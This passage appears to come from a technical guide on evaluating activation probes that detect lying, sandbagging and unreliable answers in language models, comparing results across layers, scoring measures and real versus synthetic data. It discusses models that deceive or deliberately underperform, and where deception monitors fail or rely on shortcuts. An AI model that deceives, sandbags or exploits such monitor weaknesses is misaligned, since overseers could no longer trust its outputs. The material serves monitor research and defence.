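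| What the probe reads | Own distribution | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the response | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, average over the response | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Middle layer, last token of the response | 0.57 | 0.09 |

The first column alone would give a developer no reason to prefer the average to the last token. Changing the layer also produced most of the recovery in Kumar's probes for lies told in different styles.

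*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* seems to contradict this, because the choice of layer explained only 2.7% of the variation among its 2,000 probes. But those probes read only three layers of Gemma 2 9B, none near the beginning or the end, where Stacey and colleagues found the largest losses. The two results are compatible if most middle layers work about equally well.

Changing the token that a probe reads can also improve its performance on one test and reduce it on another. Von Klinski and colleagues moved a truth probe from the last word of a statement to the marker that ends the model's turn. Its AUROC rose from 0.628 to 0.900 on the model's own answers in persona, but fell from 0.621 to 0.465 on their test of a persona's private belief.

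### A different measure of success

The final step is to check whether the conclusion holds under another reasonable definition of a right answer. Stacey and colleagues compared their automatic measure of factual consistency, AlignScore, with a language model acting as a judge. The table shows the results on long answers to medical research questions from PubMedQA.

| Source of the training data | Scored by AlignScore | Scored by a judge |
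|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| A mix of datasets, excluding PubMedQA | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.08 | 0.37 |

Excluding PubMedQA from the training mix removes nearly all of the probe's performance as measured by AlignScore, but about a tenth as measured by the judge's scores. The judge doesn't consistently give the higher score, since it gives the lower one when the training data come from several datasets for a different task. These are single training runs on one dataset, so the individual numbers are uncertain, but the two measures clearly differ on which shift is harmful.

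The judge and AlignScore seem to measure different things. A probe trained on the judge's labels scored −0.08 when evaluated with AlignScore on PubMedQA, even without distribution shift. One reason may be that AlignScore gave low scores to answers that said only "yes" or "no".

One of the researchers also compared 50 pairs of answers from each of three datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the researcher and 0 is no agreement beyond chance, AlignScore reached 0.84 on short science answers but only 0.32 on news summaries. The judge reached 0.80 and 0.52. Neither measure is therefore reliable enough on long text to settle whether a probe is robust. Testers working with long text should have people grade a few hundred answers before redesigning the probe.

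### Repairing a probe without labels from the new data

Training on the new data requires labels, and a developer may have none. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to repair a probe using only its original training data. They trained it on Llama-3.1-8B's activations from role-play, then tested it on lies about insider trading and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

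They first found the principal components of the training activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the top 100. To see what was possible, they then searched for the best components one at a time using labelled test examples, but still fitted the probe's weights only on role-play. Between 8 and 15 components were enough to nearly match probes trained on the test scenarios.

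Yoo and Skapars then tried to choose the components without any test data. For each component, a language model read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the difference between the two groups, and rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference would generalise. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

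| Components used by the probe | AUROC on insider trading reports | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (full activations) | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| The 19 that the language model rated highest | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen using labelled test examples | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice of components closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. On a third test, where the model had to confirm its earlier lie, the original probe already scored 0.874, so there was little to gain. Keeping the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on the two tests in the table, so the improvement didn't come just from using fewer components.

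The result of the search with test labels is less surprising than it looks, because choosing a dozen components out of 100 by their results on a scenario amounts to training on that scenario, even if the weights come from elsewhere. The language model's selection is more useful because a developer could repeat the method before any real cases appear. But the evidence covers only one model, one layer and one training set, and a sandbagging AUROC of 0.662 is too low for a monitor.

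Yoo and Skapars also found that most of the components with the largest weights in the original probe did not transfer. These components appeared to reflect surface features of the role-play. Reading the examples that score highest and lowest on a probe's most heavily weighted components is therefore a quick way to look for a shortcut without new data.

### When real and synthetic tests disagree

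When a probe's results differ between tests, the cause may be the tests themselves. Before attributing the difference to the probe, the tester should check that it is too large to be explained by statistical uncertainty, and train a new probe on each dataset. If a new probe also fails on the dataset it was trained for, that dataset may be mislabelled or too hard for any probe of this kind.

If a probe does well on real data but badly on synthetic data, it probably relies on a shortcut that holds in real use but not in the synthetic cases. The closest published example is the truth probe of von Klinski and colleagues. After the change of token, it scored 0.900 on answers the model had written in persona and 0.164 on the artificial compliance test, in which the prompt demanded an answer in a particular kind of bracket. The persona answers were also staged, but they are much closer to what a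 deployed model writes.

The report on the probe should state both that it works on personas and that it fails when a prompt's formatting rules demand a false answer. How much the failure matters depends on how common such cases are. If the tester reads 500 real positives and finds no such cases, then with 95% confidence they make up less than 0.6% of real positives. If the probe catches 90% of other positives and only 10% of these, they lower the overall true positive rate by less than half a percentage point.

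An operator could reasonably accept that loss for the traffic in the sample, but would have to redo the calculation for a new customer whose prompts are full of formatting rules.

**Good results on synthetic data but bad results on real data** are the more worrying combination, and it may often go unnoticed. Stacey and colleagues surveyed earlier studies of probes that predict whether a model's output is reliable, and found that favourable claims about robustness often came from synthetic tests. More than half of the studies tested only one type of shift.

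A decision about deployment should give more weight to the result on real data, unless the labels for that data are wrong. The result on synthetic data helps to find the cause of the drop, because it shows that the probe can detect the property in at least some text. The tester can have the generator rewrite the real items without changing their meaning. If the score recovers, the probe probably depended on the generator's style, as seems to have happened with the medical exam answers. If the score stays low, the real data may contain situations that the generator never produced, and sorting the errors by kind of conversation should show which ones.

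Good results on synthetic data can also make a method look easier to apply than it is. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* proposes using a different probe for each type of deception. In synthetic tests where the type was known in advance, such probes often beat the standard one. On the ten deception datasets, choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the mean AUROC by 0.108. A single probe chosen beforehand on separate examples raised it by only 0.032. The datasets don't show how much of the remaining gain a developer could get by matching probes to threats in advance.

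For rare behaviours such as deception, the real data often contain only negatives, so the tester can't directly check whether the true positive rate measured on synthetic data holds on real data. A probe might catch 80% of synthetic lies at a threshold that flags 1% of synthetic honest answers, but flag 6% of real honest answers at the same threshold. The tester should raise the threshold until the probe flags 1% of the real answers, then measure the true positive rate on the synthetic lies again. If it falls from 80% to 30%, the tester should report 30% and state that all the lies were synthetic.
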